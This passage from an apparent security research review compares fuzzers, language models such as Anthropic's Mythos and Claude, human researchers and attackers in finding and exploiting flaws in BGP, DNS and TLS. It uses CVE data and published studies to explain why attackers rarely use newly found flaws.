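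*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes the widest comparison, using 176,384 CVEs published since January 2024. It compares 13 organisations that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. Anthropic gave access to 12 of the 13, including Cisco and the Linux Foundation, in April 2026, and IBM joined in May.

The 13 organisations more than doubled their published flaws relative to the Chinese firms. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks and weak cryptography, increased about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can confirm. This is good evidence that language models are less limited to finding crashes than fuzzers are.

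Attackers did not use more flaws, however. Both before and after April, they exploited about 6.5 flaws a month in these organisations' products within three months of publication. Mosk concludes that attackers were not using the additional flaws. The number of attacks is small, so the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate change. Attackers had also probably prepared many of the mid-2026 attacks before the model existed.

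The browser studies are a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use in BGP, DNS and TLS. A browser runs code from any website on a personal computer, so attackers have good reason to look for memory errors that could help them take over the machine. A similar error in a route validator will usually just stop it, which gains an attacker little. The studies' finding that different searchers turn up different flaws seems more general, since it fits what happened when several teams tested DNS resolvers and TLS libraries.

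### The four kinds of weakness by finder

Each cell of the table gives one typical case or the reason there is none. The table does not show how common such cases are.

| Weakness | Fuzzing | Language models | Human researchers | Known attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation flaw with a crash or memory error | Found most of the flaws in route validators | Found decades-old memory errors in OpenSSL | Found Heartbleed by reading code | Used Heartbleed within days of its announcement |
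| Logic flaw | Found cache poisoning by comparing resolvers | Found an OpenSSL tool that signed only part of a file | Found a faulty choice of key agreement in OpenSSL | Used a Windows flaw that accepted forged certificates |
| Specification flaw | Exposes vague rules but misses flaws that all programs share | Helped to find three ways to flush a resolver's cache | Found KeyTrap and POODLE by studying the protocols | Hijack routes by relying on BGP's trust in neighbours |
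| Operational attack | Cannot find one, since no code is at fault | No published discovery in these systems | Traced the Orange España attack to a stolen password | Take over accounts at registries and registrars |

Formal analysis doesn't fit any of the columns, though it found a gap in the DNSSEC standards in 2025. It can also miss such gaps. Jacobsen and colleagues write that a 2010 formal analysis proved DNSSEC secure, and that researchers later showed how to make resolvers accept weaker protection than a domain's owner intended.

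Attackers appear in every row, but defenders had already published several of the software flaws that attackers used in the first two rows. Only the last row has a weakness that is almost exclusive to attackers.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the oracle, the test used to decide whether a program has misbehaved. A crash detector misses most logic flaws, while people can judge more flexibly. The security testers interviewed in *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) watched a program's replies for behaviour they didn't expect, and attributed their intuition to experience. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, a University of Maryland thesis, found that experts and non-experts search in the same way but draw on different experience.

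The oracle does not explain everything. Mozilla rated Firefox flaws as serious largely on symptoms that AddressSanitizer reports, and its fuzzers can use the same detector. Much of what the models added in Firefox came from running code in states that fuzzers had not reached. The oracle also does not explain why attackers ignore crashes that any fuzzer would recognise.

Attackers' needs explain that much better. They want methods that take few resources and work every time, and clever flaws often offer neither advantage. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) found that professional hackers rely heavily on existing tools and build new ones only as a last resort, because building them takes many resources. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) found that criminals save resources in the same way. The exploit kits they bought, which drove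 millions of attacks, had settled at three or four exploits each, and attackers reused an exploit for almost two years before replacing it on a large scale.

This fits the attacks on BGP and DNS, most of which needed no software flaw, and how quickly attackers used Heartbleed once others had found it. If language models keep making flaws easier to find and use, attackers may rely on more of them.

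However, some attackers do find new flaws, at least in widely used products where one flaw gives access to many machines. Of the flaws published in the 13 organisations' products between January 2024 and March 2026, Mosk counted 221 that attackers used. Attacks on 57% of these had started by the day of publication.

Gaps in the record also distort the comparison, because attackers hide what they find, and whether anyone notices an attack depends on who is watching the target. For the 13 organisations' products, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day the flaw was published. For Chinese products, where the exploited flaws were mostly in routers and cameras, the median delay was 175 days. Routers, resolvers and validators often run for years with nobody examining their crashes, so evidence of attacks on them may also appear late. Mosk also found no named finder for 27%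 of all the flaws.

Of these explanations, attackers' preference for methods that take little effort probably accounts for most of the gap between recorded attacks and the flaws that search has found in the three protocols. The oracle better explains the differences among defenders. Incomplete records could hide other attacks, especially by spies, but nobody has data showing how many.

### Machines that people steer

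One objection to comparing automated search with human attackers is that the two overlap. People build the search programs, choose the targets and judge the results, and attackers can run the same programs.

In recent work, people have helped choose what automated systems search and have checked the results. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after 20 minutes, and three of Anthropic's researchers checked it before sending it to Mozilla. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's staff partly decide which files its own system searches, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes and the system behind them. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that about 90 of Anthropic's first 112 reports concerned crashes and logic errors that were not security flaws.

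*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, describes a way to organise a human team around fuzzers. Beginners set up fuzzers for as many programs as they can and leave the difficult ones to experts. In an experiment with two teams, this worked better than having everyone study one program in depth. The researchers came from the US military and the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so some attackers probably use fuzzing routinely.

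People find flaws even when they use automated tools. A column headed "fuzzing" or "language models" describes the method they used, and how much of the work they did themselves varies. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) say that earlier tools needed people's knowledge and intervention throughout, and propose AI agents that can make more of the decisions themselves. As agents take over more decisions, comparing people with machines will tell us less.

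Researchers and attackers have different aims even when they use the same tools. A researcher who fuzzes a DNS resolver reports both crashes and flaws that let it accept forged records. A spy using the same fuzzer would probably keep the flaws that let false records through and discard most of the crashes. A thief might not use a fuzzer at all while a stolen password still works.
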